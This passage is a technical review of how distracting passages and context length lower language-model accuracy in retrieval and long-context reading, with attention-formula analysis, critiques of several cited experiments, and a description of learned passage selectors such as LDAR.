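The plateau could be partly due to the order in which passages were added. A thousand search results for one question can't all be equally distracting. If the highest-ranked passages went in first, the later ones would do less harm because they are less relevant.

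### The attention formula

Gao and colleagues explain the curve by the way attention divides its weight. The weight on each token is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Suppose that a context has one gold passage and N distractors of the same length. Every gold token has score s_g, every hard-distractor token s_h and every easy-distractor token s_e. Ignoring the question and instructions, the gold passage receives

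gold attention = e^(s_g) / [ e^(s_g) + pN e^(s_h) + (1 − p)N e^(s_e) ].

What matters is how far the gold passage outscores each kind of distractor. Call these margins Δ_h = s_g − s_h and Δ_e = s_g − s_e. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_g) gives

gold attention = 1 / ( 1 + N [ p e^(−Δ_h) + (1 − p) e^(−Δ_e) ] ).

The paper's version counts distractors in tokens but omits the length of the gold passage, which can make attention to the gold passage about a hundred times too small. Counting whole passages avoids this error and keeps the general shape of the curve.

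The paper illustrates the effect with 100 distractors and scores of 9 for gold, 8 for each hard distractor and 1 for each easy one. Each hard distractor adds e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 to the denominator, and each easy one adds e^(−8) ≈ 0.0003.

| Hard distractors among the 100 | Gold attention |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.97 |

Filtering out 50 of 100 hard distractors raises gold attention from 0.03 to 0.05, while filtering out 90 raises it to 0.21, about a fifth of the possible gain. Deleting those 90 passages has nearly the same effect as replacing them with easy ones, which together add only 0.03 to the denominator.

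The curve bends because each hard distractor adds the same amount to a growing denominator. The first one lowers gold attention by 0.25, and the eleventh by less than 0.02. If D is the denominator and γ = N(e^(−Δ_h) − e^(−Δ_e)), the slope is −γ/D² and the second derivative is 2γ²/D³, which is positive whenever the two kinds of distractor have different margins. The curve therefore falls fastest at the start.

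The formula predicts attention, but accuracy need not change in proportion to it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured both in five small models that had to find a number in a long context. The logarithm of attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A model with that threshold could tolerate about five hard distractors in the example above.

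#### When the curve is only guessing

Accuracy fell even more steeply in a smaller experiment. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code among 50 distracting sentences. Some were decoys that copied the true sentence but gave another number. Accuracy was 100% with no decoys, 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. From five to 35 decoys, it stayed between 7 and 13%.

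Random guessing among the codes could explain this result, even though it looks like the same effect. A reader that picked a code at random would have an expected accuracy of 50% with one decoy, 33% with two and 17% with five. With 15 trials per point, the measured scores are compatible with guessing. The formula gives the same numbers if gold and decoys have equal scores, meaning the reader has no way to tell which statement is true. Gao and colleagues' curve is better evidence of distraction because their distractors don't contain the answer and can be rejected.

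### How far gold outscores the distractors

The scores of 9, 8 and 1 are illustrative. To obtain real margins, Gao and colleagues looked at retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B. *DySCO* (2026) describes these as the few attention heads, usually under 5% of the total, that find and copy text from the context. Gao and colleagues used 50 questions to choose the heads that scored the gold passage highest, then measured the margins on the other 150.

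Gold tokens outscored filler by about 7 to 10 and hard distractors by about 2 to 3. The difference between the two margins averaged 5.83, so a hard distractor token adds about 340 times (e^5.83) as much to the softmax denominator as a filler token. When hard distractors make up 10% of the non-gold tokens, they contribute 97% of the non-gold part of the denominator. The difference shrank from 8.0 at a hard share of 1% to 4.1 at 90%, which makes the early loss even steeper. In Llama-3.2-1B, the difference averaged 6.52.

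With these margins, the formula can estimate how many hard distractors a reader can tolerate. If the filler takes no attention, gold keeps at least half of the attention when there are no more than e^(Δ_h) hard distractors, which is about 7 passages for a margin of 2 and 20 for a margin of 3. This limit applies to the number left in the context, so removing 90% is ample if the search returned 50 hard distractors, since 5 remain, but far too little if it returned 1,000, since 100 remain.

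The same calculation shows that a longer context needs a larger margin if it contains more hard distractors. Keeping half of the attention on the gold text requires a margin of 2.3 against 10 hard distractors, 4.6 against 100 and 6.9 against 1,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the required margin grows with the logarithm of the context length.

A rough check supports the formula. With margins of 2.5 for hard distractors and 8.33 for filler, the formula gives a drop ratio of 0.88 for 1,000 passages and 0.29 for 32. Llama-3.1-8B's measured ratios were 0.76 at 128,000 tokens and 0.29 at 4,000. The exact match at the shorter length is partly luck, because the margins vary and the formula treats every token in a passage equally, although a few high-scoring tokens can take most of a passage's attention.

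### Sharpening attention

Gao and colleagues divided every attention score by a temperature of 0.9 when Llama-3.1-8B answered, and accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. Dividing by 0.9 widens the gaps between scores, which should help the gold passage if it has the highest score. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change disrupted a model trained at a temperature of 1.

By the formula, with 1,000 distractors, 10% of them hard, a temperature of 0.9 raises gold attention only from 0.11 to 0.14. Because the possible benefit was so small, the test provides little evidence about stronger or more selective changes, and Gao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that simple changes at inference can't reduce the effect.

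Sharpening can be part of a model's design. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical justification for increasing it with the logarithm of the context length, as the Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, already do. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* argues that a fix at inference has to improve how well the query matches the evidence, for example by updating the queries, and that generating more text with the same weights won't help.

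### Two filtering experiments

The main tests kept the context length fixed, but a real filter also shortens the context. Gao and colleagues ran two more experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to see whether removing distractors or shortening the context matters more.

The first compares two filters. One starts with 80% hard and 20% random passages and removes only hard ones. The other starts with 20% hard and 80% random passages and removes only random ones. Both shorten the context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in steps of about 20,000. The table also shows the gold attention that the formula predicts, using the same margins as before and treating random passages as filler.

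| Context (tokens) | Hard tokens left, removing hard | Predicted gold attention | Hard tokens left, removing random | Predicted gold attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 105,000 | 0.01 | 26,000 | 0.05 |
| 89,000 | 63,000 | 0.02 | 26,000 | 0.05 |
| 47,000 | 21,000 | 0.07 | 26,000 | 0.05 |
| 27,000 | 800 | 0.63 | 26,000 | 0.05 |

Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount under both filters until the context had shrunk to 47,000 tokens. The filter that removed hard passages did better only in the last step. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from the shorter context, and that removing hard distractors adds a benefit only when almost none are left.

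In the second experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the context over the same range but kept the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the context became shorter, and the three curves largely overlapped. They interpret this as the effect of length alone.

#### Do these experiments isolate length?

The second experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of the number of hard distractors, because shrinking the context at a fixed proportion also removes about four-fifths of them. At a share of 20%, the hard text falls from 26,000 tokens to about 5,400, and at 80% from 105,000 to about 21,600. The formula has no separate term for length, yet it predicts that gold attention would rise from 0.05 to 0.22 at the 20% share and from 0.01 to 0.07 at 80%. We would therefore expect better accuracy even if only the number of hard distractors mattered. The overlap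 of the curves fits the formula less well, because the 20% context always has far fewer hard distractors than the 80% one.

In the first experiment, the matching gains down to 47,000 tokens are also not very surprising, because the two filters start with similar scores and pass through nearly the same context. Both start on the flat part of the curve. In the fixed-length tests with random passages, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.4 with 80% hard distractors and 64.5 with 20%. At 47,000 tokens, the two contexts are almost the same, with 21,000 hard tokens in one and 26,000 in the other.

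The last step is the fairest comparison, because both filters start from similar contexts and remove 20,000 tokens. Removing the hard passages gives better results. The fixed-length tests at 32,000 tokens give a rough idea of how large the difference is. When the share of hard distractors rises from 3%, with the rest random passages, to 100%, Llama-3.1-8B's average score falls from 83.3 to 75.8 and Qwen2.5-7B's falls from 68.0 to 53.1.

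The formula predicts no gain from removing random passages, because this filter never changes the amount of hard text. Random passages may attract more attention than filler. The measured margins don't test this because they compare gold only with filler, but Qwen2.5-7B does much worse among random passages. With 128,000 tokens and no hard distractors, it averages 72.5 among filler and 37.2 among random passages. (These averages leave out PopQA, where a score of 91.0 with random passages looks like a misprint, since it falls to 41.0 with 1% hard distractors.) If gold outscored random passages by only 4, the roughly 840 random passages at the start would compete about as strongly as the 210 hard ones.

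#### The same hard text at different lengths

The fixed-length scores allow a better test. A context of 128,000 tokens with 20% hard distractors, one of 64,000 with 40% and one of 32,000 with 80% all contain about 26,000 tokens of hard text. Only the amount of other text changes, as it does for the filter that removes random passages. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Reader | Other text | 128,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
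|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Filler | 69.5 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| | Random | 64.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Filler | 37.6 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| | Random | 29.3 | 49.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Filler | 82.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| | Random | 82.0 | 83.9 | 83.4 |

Shortening the context helps the two smaller readers, even when the hard text stays. Most of the gain comes from cutting the context from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens. Removing filler helps almost as much as removing random passages, so competition from random passages can't fully explain the gain.

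Filler does less harm on its own. With no hard distractors, cutting the context from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 raises Llama-3.1-8B's average by 3.3 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 4.1, compared with 5.6 and 18.6 in the table. Length and hard distractors seem to make each other more harmful, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. This may be because the gold passage's margin over hard distractors shrinks in longer contexts. Measuring that margin at both lengths would test this.

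Qwen3-Next-80B, the strongest reader tested, was not in the filtering experiments, but its scores suggest a different conclusion, that most of the benefit comes from removing hard distractors. With the hard text held constant, cutting the context to a quarter of its length adds only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Going from 128,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors to 32,000 with 3%, which is close to what the filter that removes hard passages starts and ends with, raises the model's average from 77.3 to 91.1.

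### Filtering for stronger readers

Newer reader models may not lose accuracy sharply when the first distractors are added. In *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), the distractors are whole documents, mostly 10 to 40 pages long, placed around the one document that answers the question. GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% of 270 questions correctly from the right document alone, 73.7% with two hard distractors and 70.7% with four. The first pair therefore lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and the second by 3.0. With random documents of similar length, accuracy was 76.7% with two and 74.8% with four. The overall difference between hard and random documents is statistically significant (p = 0.016).

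The other two models gave mixed results. Four hard documents lowered Grok 4.3's score by 6.2 points and four random ones lowered it by 3.7, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four hard documents than with four random ones. The formula also predicts small, even losses when gold has a large lead, because the denominator stays close to 1 and each distractor takes about as much attention as the last. A filter that removes half of the hard distractors would then recover about half of the loss.

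Ghaffari and colleagues tested a real filter on a stronger reader, GPT-4.1. They put 100 HotpotQA questions in contexts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens, made up of each question's own ten paragraphs and others from a shared pool. The filter ranked the paragraphs with BM25 and kept the best ones in their original order. These are some of the exact-match scores:

| Context (tokens) | Paragraphs kept | Questions with all gold kept (%) | Full context | Filtered |
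|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 16 of 232 | 92 | 65 | 65 |
| 128,000 | 16 of 930 | 86 | 59 | 64 |
| 256,000 | 16 of 1,857 | 82 | 59 | 58 |
| 256,000 | 128 of 1,857 | 94 | 59 | 64 |
| 512,000 | 16 of 3,711 | 79 | 57 | 59 |
| 512,000 | 192 of 3,711 | 93 | 57 | 64 |

Filtering made no clear difference up to 32,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, with 16 paragraphs kept, it raised accuracy from 59.5% to 70.9% on the questions where the filter kept all the gold evidence. The filter lost evidence on the other 21 questions, which cancelled most of that gain. The filtered reader got only three of those 21 right, so g in the break-even formula is about 0.14. The filter therefore needs a recall of 0.75 to break even, just below its actual recall of 0.79.

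Keeping 192 paragraphs instead of 16 restored most of the missing evidence. On questions where the filter kept the gold evidence, the gain was still 9.7 points, only slightly smaller than with 16. The overall gain of 7 points is borderline, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 14.

This result bears on Gao and colleagues' advice to put precision (few distractors) ahead of recall. The plain-language summary of *The First Drop of Ink* also recommends keeping misleading text out of the input, because removing it after the search brings limited recovery. But the reader model gets the same context whether the retriever or a later filter drops a passage. And for GPT-4.1, keeping twelve times as many paragraphs worked better because it preserved the evidence. However, most of the paragraphs in the shared pool belonged to other questions, so the extra ones were probably less distracting than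 Gao and colleagues' hard distractors. Repeating the test with a context full of hard distractors would show whether GPT-4.1 still does better with that many paragraphs.

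## Whether length or competing text does the damage

A filter shortens the context and also removes text that competes with the gold passage. Two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether length or competing text does the harm. If length does, deleting almost anything except the evidence helps, and a crude filter is good enough. If competing text does, the filter has to remove the right passages, and a reader trained to tell the gold passage from competing ones might not need a filter.

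### Hiding the filler from the reader

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can fail when nothing distracts it. Each prompt contained the evidence, then filler, then the question. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding three of 50 listed numbers.

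One study first tested whether models could find the evidence by asking them to repeat it word for word. In a 30,000-token context filled with essays, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when blank spaces replaced the essays, even with the evidence right next to the question.

In the last test, they blocked all attention to the filler but left every token's position number unchanged. The model then had only the evidence and the question to work with, numbered as if thousands of tokens lay between them. The table shows accuracy without filler and the points lost with hidden filler:

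| Task | Llama, no filler | Lost at 7,500 tokens | Lost at 30,000 | Mistral-7B, no filler | Lost at 7,500 | Lost at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 15.9 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, but one of their own results fits this poorly. On HumanEval, 30,000 visible spaces lowered Llama's score by 19.4 points, while the same amount of hidden filler lowered it by 50.0. If length were the only cause, hiding the filler could not lower the score further.

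Larger models lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K. (The Claude scores are hard to use, because the rows for two different tasks are identical.)

The proposed remedy is to have the model copy out the evidence, then answer from the copy in a fresh prompt. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of filler essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5 to 66.7. It also added 5.6 points with no filler, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. On a question-answering task from RULER, GPT-4o improved from 68.4 to 72.4 at 32,000 tokens.

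### Neutral, competing and hidden text at equal length

Liu later tested the same claim on a simpler task. The context contains one true statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to complete the same sentence at the end. The context length and the statement's position stay fixed while the surrounding text changes. That text is neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), competing (more statements about secret codes) or neutral but hidden from attention.

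The measure of harm is

loss = ln(p_short / p_context),

where p_short is the probability of the right code when the statement stands alone and p_context is its probability in the long context. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at about 32,000 tokens. The accuracy range for competing text covers all lengths from 8,000 tokens up, and the losses for neutral text are for random numbers.

| Surrounding text | Accuracy | Median loss | Probability of the right code divided by |
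|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.96–0.99 | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Neutral, hidden | 0.48–0.54 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Competing | 0.11–0.21 | 4.76 | 117 |

Visible neutral text barely lowered accuracy, which stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 at all lengths from 8,000 tokens up. Hiding random numbers from the model lowered accuracy by 46 points.

The position numbers may explain this. Attention depends partly on how far apart two tokens are. In ordinary training text, two tokens 30,000 places apart have other tokens at every position between them. With hidden filler, the evidence might occupy positions 1 to 20 and the question positions 30,021 to 30,040, with nothing between them. Liu argues that such gaps never occur in training, so the loss from hidden filler doesn't measure the effect of length. The loss varies by model, and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 on the same scale.

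Liu also repeated the hidden-filler test on MMLU with two other models and found similar losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. In a further MMLU test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% for visible neutral text, 53.9% for hidden text and 36.0% for spaces. Blank space is evidently not neutral for this model, which casts doubt on the other test Du and colleagues designed to remove distraction.

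The result of their first test still holds, however. The essays were ordinary visible text with no rival answers, yet accuracy fell on all four tasks. Liu did not test visible text beyond 4,096 tokens on MMLU, and accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it doesn't hurt simple lookup.

### Competition or contradiction

The competing statements in Liu's test use 51 nouns, chosen at random, so some of them repeat the river with a different code. Nothing in the text shows which code is right, so even a perfect reader could only guess.

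A reader that spread its probability evenly over the true code and k rivals would have a loss of ln(k + 1). The average number of rivals grows in proportion to length and reaches 50.5 at 32,768 tokens, so this loss is easy to estimate:

| Tokens | Rival codes for the same noun | Loss from an even guess | Measured median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 13 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 16,000 | 25 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
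| 24,000 | 38 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 32,000 | 50 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Most of the measured loss is therefore what any reader would suffer. (The match is rough, since accuracies of 11 to 21% are above the 2 to 7% that guessing would give.)

Some contexts of up to 2,048 tokens contained no contradictory statement about the right noun. In those contexts, accuracy across the five models was 0.97 to 1.00, and statements about other nouns did little harm. With at least one contradictory statement, accuracy was 0.25 to 0.52. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradictory statement, so the experiment doesn't show how statements about other nouns alone affect accuracy in long contexts.

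A statement about another noun is like the sentence about Robert Lincoln's birth in the Lincoln example, and a rival code is like a passage that gives a false date for his father. Real hard distractors of the first kind lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in Amiraz and colleagues' tests. Matching a noun exactly is probably too easy to show this drop.

#### What attention predicts

Attention on the evidence predicted failure far better than context length did. Across Liu's 126,473 trials, attention explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of context length explained 2 to 8%. Those trials cover only 512 to 2,048 tokens, a range in which length could hardly explain much. But the gap was similar from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where attention explained 32% and length 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

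Comparing attention with length as predictors of failure favours attention, because attention is part of how the model produces its answer, while length is a property of the input. A longer context could do harm by lowering attention to the evidence. In contexts without a contradiction, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance. Attention seems to predict failure mainly because rival codes draw it away from the true one. Liu did not change attention directly, so the result is a correlation.

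### Swapping passages while keeping the length

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) avoids contradictory codes by testing with real passages from SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. Each context had 20 passages of 50 words, about 1,500 tokens in all. The hard version combined the gold passage with the 19 passages that BM25 ranked highest among those lacking the answer. The easier version replaced 15 of those 19 with passages from far down the ranking.

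| Reader | Measure | Gold only | Hard | Easier | Gain from the swap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | EM | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| | F1 | 70.4 | 45.9 | 51.6 | 5.7 (1.6 to 9.9) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | EM | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |
| | F1 | 68.3 | 38.7 | 45.5 | 6.8 (1.5 to 12.2) |

The share of outputs that contained the right answer anywhere also rose, by 7.0 points for Phi-2 and 9.0 for Qwen. Competing text therefore hurts performance even when length is fixed and the text contains no deliberate contradictions.

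The swap recovered only about a fifth of the loss caused by the distractors. The rest can't simply be attributed to length, because the context still contained four hard passages. If the first few hard distractors cause most of the loss, as Gao and colleagues found, those four could account for much of what remained. A version with 19 low-ranked passages would help settle this.

With 80-word passages, the swap did not improve Qwen's exact match and raised its F1 by only 2.0 points. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer passages are easier to tell apart because they contain more context. In the 80-word setting, the 19 hard passages had lowered exact match only from 31.0 to 29.5, so there was little loss to recover.

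### More text, more chances of a lookalike

Length and competition may be connected. Ghaffari and colleagues model each distractor's attention score as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The gold passage's score is at most γ. The reader fails if the highest-scoring distractor gets too close, so what matters is the maximum, or extreme value, of N draws. One distractor stays below a limit b with probability Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All N stay below it with probability Φ(b/σ)^N, which gives a ceiling on accuracy:

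accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(b/σ)^N.

Here a₀ is the highest accuracy possible when the gold passage gets too little attention. If the reader needs half of the attention on the gold passage, b equals γ. With γ = 3σ and a₀ = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.90 for 100 distractors, 0.41 for 1,000 and 0.20 for 10,000.

The gold passage's lead has to grow roughly as σ√(2 ln N) to keep the ceiling constant, which is 3.0σ for 100 distractors and 3.7σ for 1,000. The lead actually needs to be larger, because this calculation counts only the strongest distractor. With σ = 1, the combined weight of 1,000 distractors averages about e^7.4, so the gold passage would need a score of about 7.4 to get half the attention.

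On this account, longer text does harm only by adding passages that could score as high as the gold one. Ghaffari and colleagues call the number of such passages the effective distractor count. The idea is useful but hard to test, because they cannot measure the count separately from the errors it should predict. Attention scores in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B also did not follow a normal distribution, though Llama's highest scores were within 7% of the predicted size.

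Their behavioural tests support the general idea. Gemma-3-4B found a secret code every time, both among as many as 400 unrelated sentences and among 100 sentences about differently labelled codes, such as a "backup code". It failed only when decoys contradicted the real code, leaving a reader to guess which code was correct.

A fairer test, whose questions had a right answer, used 300 short records totaling about 20,000 tokens. One question asks for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both scored 100% when the other records were unrelated. When the other records had the same form but described different characters, Claude scored 88.9% and GPT-4.1 96.7%. Only Claude's drop is statistically significant, and it is based on just 36 answers because about a third of its calls failed. Still, the competing records reduced accuracy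 somewhat with the length held constant.

### Why removing random passages helped

Gao and colleagues improved accuracy by removing random passages from contexts of about 128,000 tokens, which is puzzling if neutral text is harmless. Their scores without hard distractors help explain this. The table averages scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, again without PopQA, for repeated filler sentences and for random Wikipedia passages.

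| Reader | Filler, 4,000 tokens | Filler, 128,000 | Random, 4,000 | Random, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75.0 | 58.3 | 67.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 72.5 | 79.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 86.2 |

Random passages harmed every reader more than repeated sentences did. They contain names, dates and facts, any of which might resemble an answer. Liu's neutral text had none of these, so the two results are compatible.

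Even repeated filler hurt the three smaller reader models at 128,000 tokens, four times the longest context in Liu's test. At 32,000 tokens, it had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 2.8 points. Length may do little harm below some threshold and more above it.

The losses varied by task. When the random passages grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 5 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but 31 on HotpotQA, where it has to combine two facts. Qwen3-Next-80B lost 1 and 16 points, respectively. These results fit with the large losses that Du and colleagues found on tasks that need several steps.

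**Model size.** The largest reader performed no worse with repeated filler. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) found a similar difference between newer models by deleting only irrelevant text. The main test, BABILong, hides short statements about people and objects in the prose of old novels. Arjmandi kept every statement and cut the prose to bring the context as close to a quarter of its original length as the statements allowed.

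| Model | Full context | A quarter, evidence kept | A quarter, middle cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

The two weaker models gained 8 and 10 points from shortening alone, while the stronger two gained almost nothing. Arjmandi says the stronger models had no room to improve, but that can't be true of Opus 4.7, which scored 20 points below GPT-5.5. The last column shows that careless shortening, by cutting out the middle, preserved all the statements in fewer than 1% of cases.

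In much longer contexts, *GraphNIAH* found no significant effect of length between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38 and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71 to 60%, but that drop could be due to chance.

#### Reasoning tasks

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) shows harm from both length and competing text by comparing the same problem at the end and in the middle of a context. With unrelated prose as filler, moving the problem to the middle made almost no difference to any of five models at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, a Qwen model lost 30 points, while MiMo-v2-Flash lost nothing. When the filler consisted of other problems with worked solutions, the losses were 94 and 88 points. In 76% of the errors in the middle position, the model gave the answer to one of the other problems, which is clear evidence of competition.

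Length may also harm reasoning without drawing attention away from the evidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write up to 74% less reasoning on average when a mathematics problem comes with a long unrelated input or as one of several tasks. Scores on a set of olympiad problems fell by 9 to 15%. If the shorter reasoning causes the errors, teaching a reader to reject distractors would not fix them.

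### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would vary length and the amount of competing text separately. It would put 0, 10 or 100 hard distractors into contexts of each of three lengths, such as 16,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and fill the rest with ordinary visible prose. It has to fix the number of distractors rather than their share of the context, because a fixed share adds distractors as the context grows. The distractors should be true statements that leave one right answer, and the distance between the evidence and the question should stay the same. If length does the harm, accuracy will fall as the context grows even with no distractors. If competing text does, accuracy will fall as distractors are added and hardly change with length.

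*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design. It combines four lengths, four levels of distractor similarity (none, low, high and conflicting), ten evidence positions and four kinds of reasoning across 3,200 samples. However, its contexts stop at 32,000 tokens, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that most of the harm from length occurs beyond that point.

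Choosing between filtering and training would require testing a reader on the same grid before and after fine-tuning on distractors. If training removed the losses from added distractors but not those from added length, the trained reader would still benefit from a shorter context, and a filter tuned for high recall would be enough.

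## Selectors trained to suit the model that reads

Which passages a filter should remove may depend on the model that reads the rest (the reader). Ordinary retrievers and re-rankers don't account for this because they are trained to rank passages by relevance to the question, and the irrelevant passages they rank highest tend to be the most distracting. Several recent designs leave the reader unchanged and train the selector instead. Some use the reader's success as the training signal, and one builds the selector from the reader's internal representations.

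### Choosing a band of passages

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, present a selector called LDAR (learning distraction-aware retrieval) that never sees any text. An ordinary dense retriever scores every passage against the question, and a small transformer receives only the list of scores. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the N passages from least to most similar to the question.
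2. Sample a lower limit q_L and an upper limit q_U, both between 0 and 1, from two probability distributions that the transformer outputs.
3. Give the reader every passage from position N × q_L to position N × q_U.
4. Set the reward r to 1 if the reader answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Update the selector's weights θ by θ ← θ + γ r ∇ log π(q_L, q_U), where γ is the step size and π is the probability of choosing that band.

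The last step raises the probability of choosing bands that led to right answers. With 200 passages, limits of 0.75 and 1 keep the 51 most similar. Lowering the upper limit to 0.98 drops the top four, which no top-k rule can do.

Restricting the selector to a continuous band makes the problem small enough to learn. A set of 200 passages has 20,100 possible bands but about 10⁶⁰ possible subsets. When Shim and colleagues let the selector decide on each passage separately, it ended up keeping nearly all of them.

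#### Passages that help alone and fail together

The reward depends on the whole set because passages can interact. Shim and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o one passage at a time, then combined only the passages that had led to a right answer. Some of the combinations produced wrong answers, and the researchers suggest that the extra material complicates the reasoning.

Suppose a question asks how much a company's revenue grew. One passage gives the totals for both years, and another gives the same totals restated after an accounting change. Either passage alone is enough to answer the question, but a reader given both may subtract a figure in one from a figure in the other. A re-ranker that scores passages one at a time would rate both highly and miss the conflict. The demonstration consists of plotted examples, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

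#### Results

The main test uses LaRA, a benchmark built from novels, financial statements and research papers. Its questions ask the reader to locate a fact, reason from the text or compare distant parts of it. Shim and colleagues trained a separate selector for each reader and task on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. These are average scores with contexts of about 128,000 tokens, for five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and four closed ones (two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5):

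| Passages given to the reader | Location, open | Location, closed | Reasoning, open | Reasoning, closed | Comparison, open | Comparison, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 62.6 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Top 5 with a re-ranker | 71.6 | 75.2 | 49.8 | 65.8 | 26.4 | 42.6 |
| Top 50 | 67.9 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 74.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| Full context | 56.2 | 88.0 | 45.1 | 76.9 | 23.8 | 56.6 |
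| LDAR | 77.3 | 90.5 | 61.7 | 82.7 | 42.9 | 65.8 |
| Share of text LDAR kept | 21% | 50% | 27% | 44% | 31% | 61% |

LDAR scores highest in every column. It also keeps about twice as much text for the closed models, which handle long contexts better, although the reward has no length term.

The tests at 32,000 tokens separate the effect of which passages are chosen from the effect of how many. For the open models, the top 25 passages made up 46 to 49% of the text. LDAR kept a similar share, 40 to 52%, but scored 10 to 13 points higher on all three tasks. Adjusting the band to each question therefore seems to do more than find a good average length.

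Shim and colleagues also found that the selector kept a narrow band of passages near the top of the ranking when a few stood out as similar to the question, and a wider band when all the scores were low and close together. For Qwen2.5-7B, it sometimes left out the top passages when similarity was lowest, and a separate test confirmed that the highest-ranked passage could act as a distractor in those cases. It never left out the top passages for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task.

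#### How far to trust the margins

LDAR's lead over full context is partly due to two readers that performed very poorly at this length. On location questions with the full text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.7 and Mistral-Nemo 28.6, while the other three open models scored 68 to 80. For those three, LDAR's average lead is about 7 points instead of 21.

The tests are also small. Individual models' scores are consistent with 98 location, 77 reasoning and 41 comparison questions, which gives a standard error of 4 to 8 points for one reader. The errors printed in the paper are mostly smaller because they measure how much the readers differ, and every reader answered the same questions.

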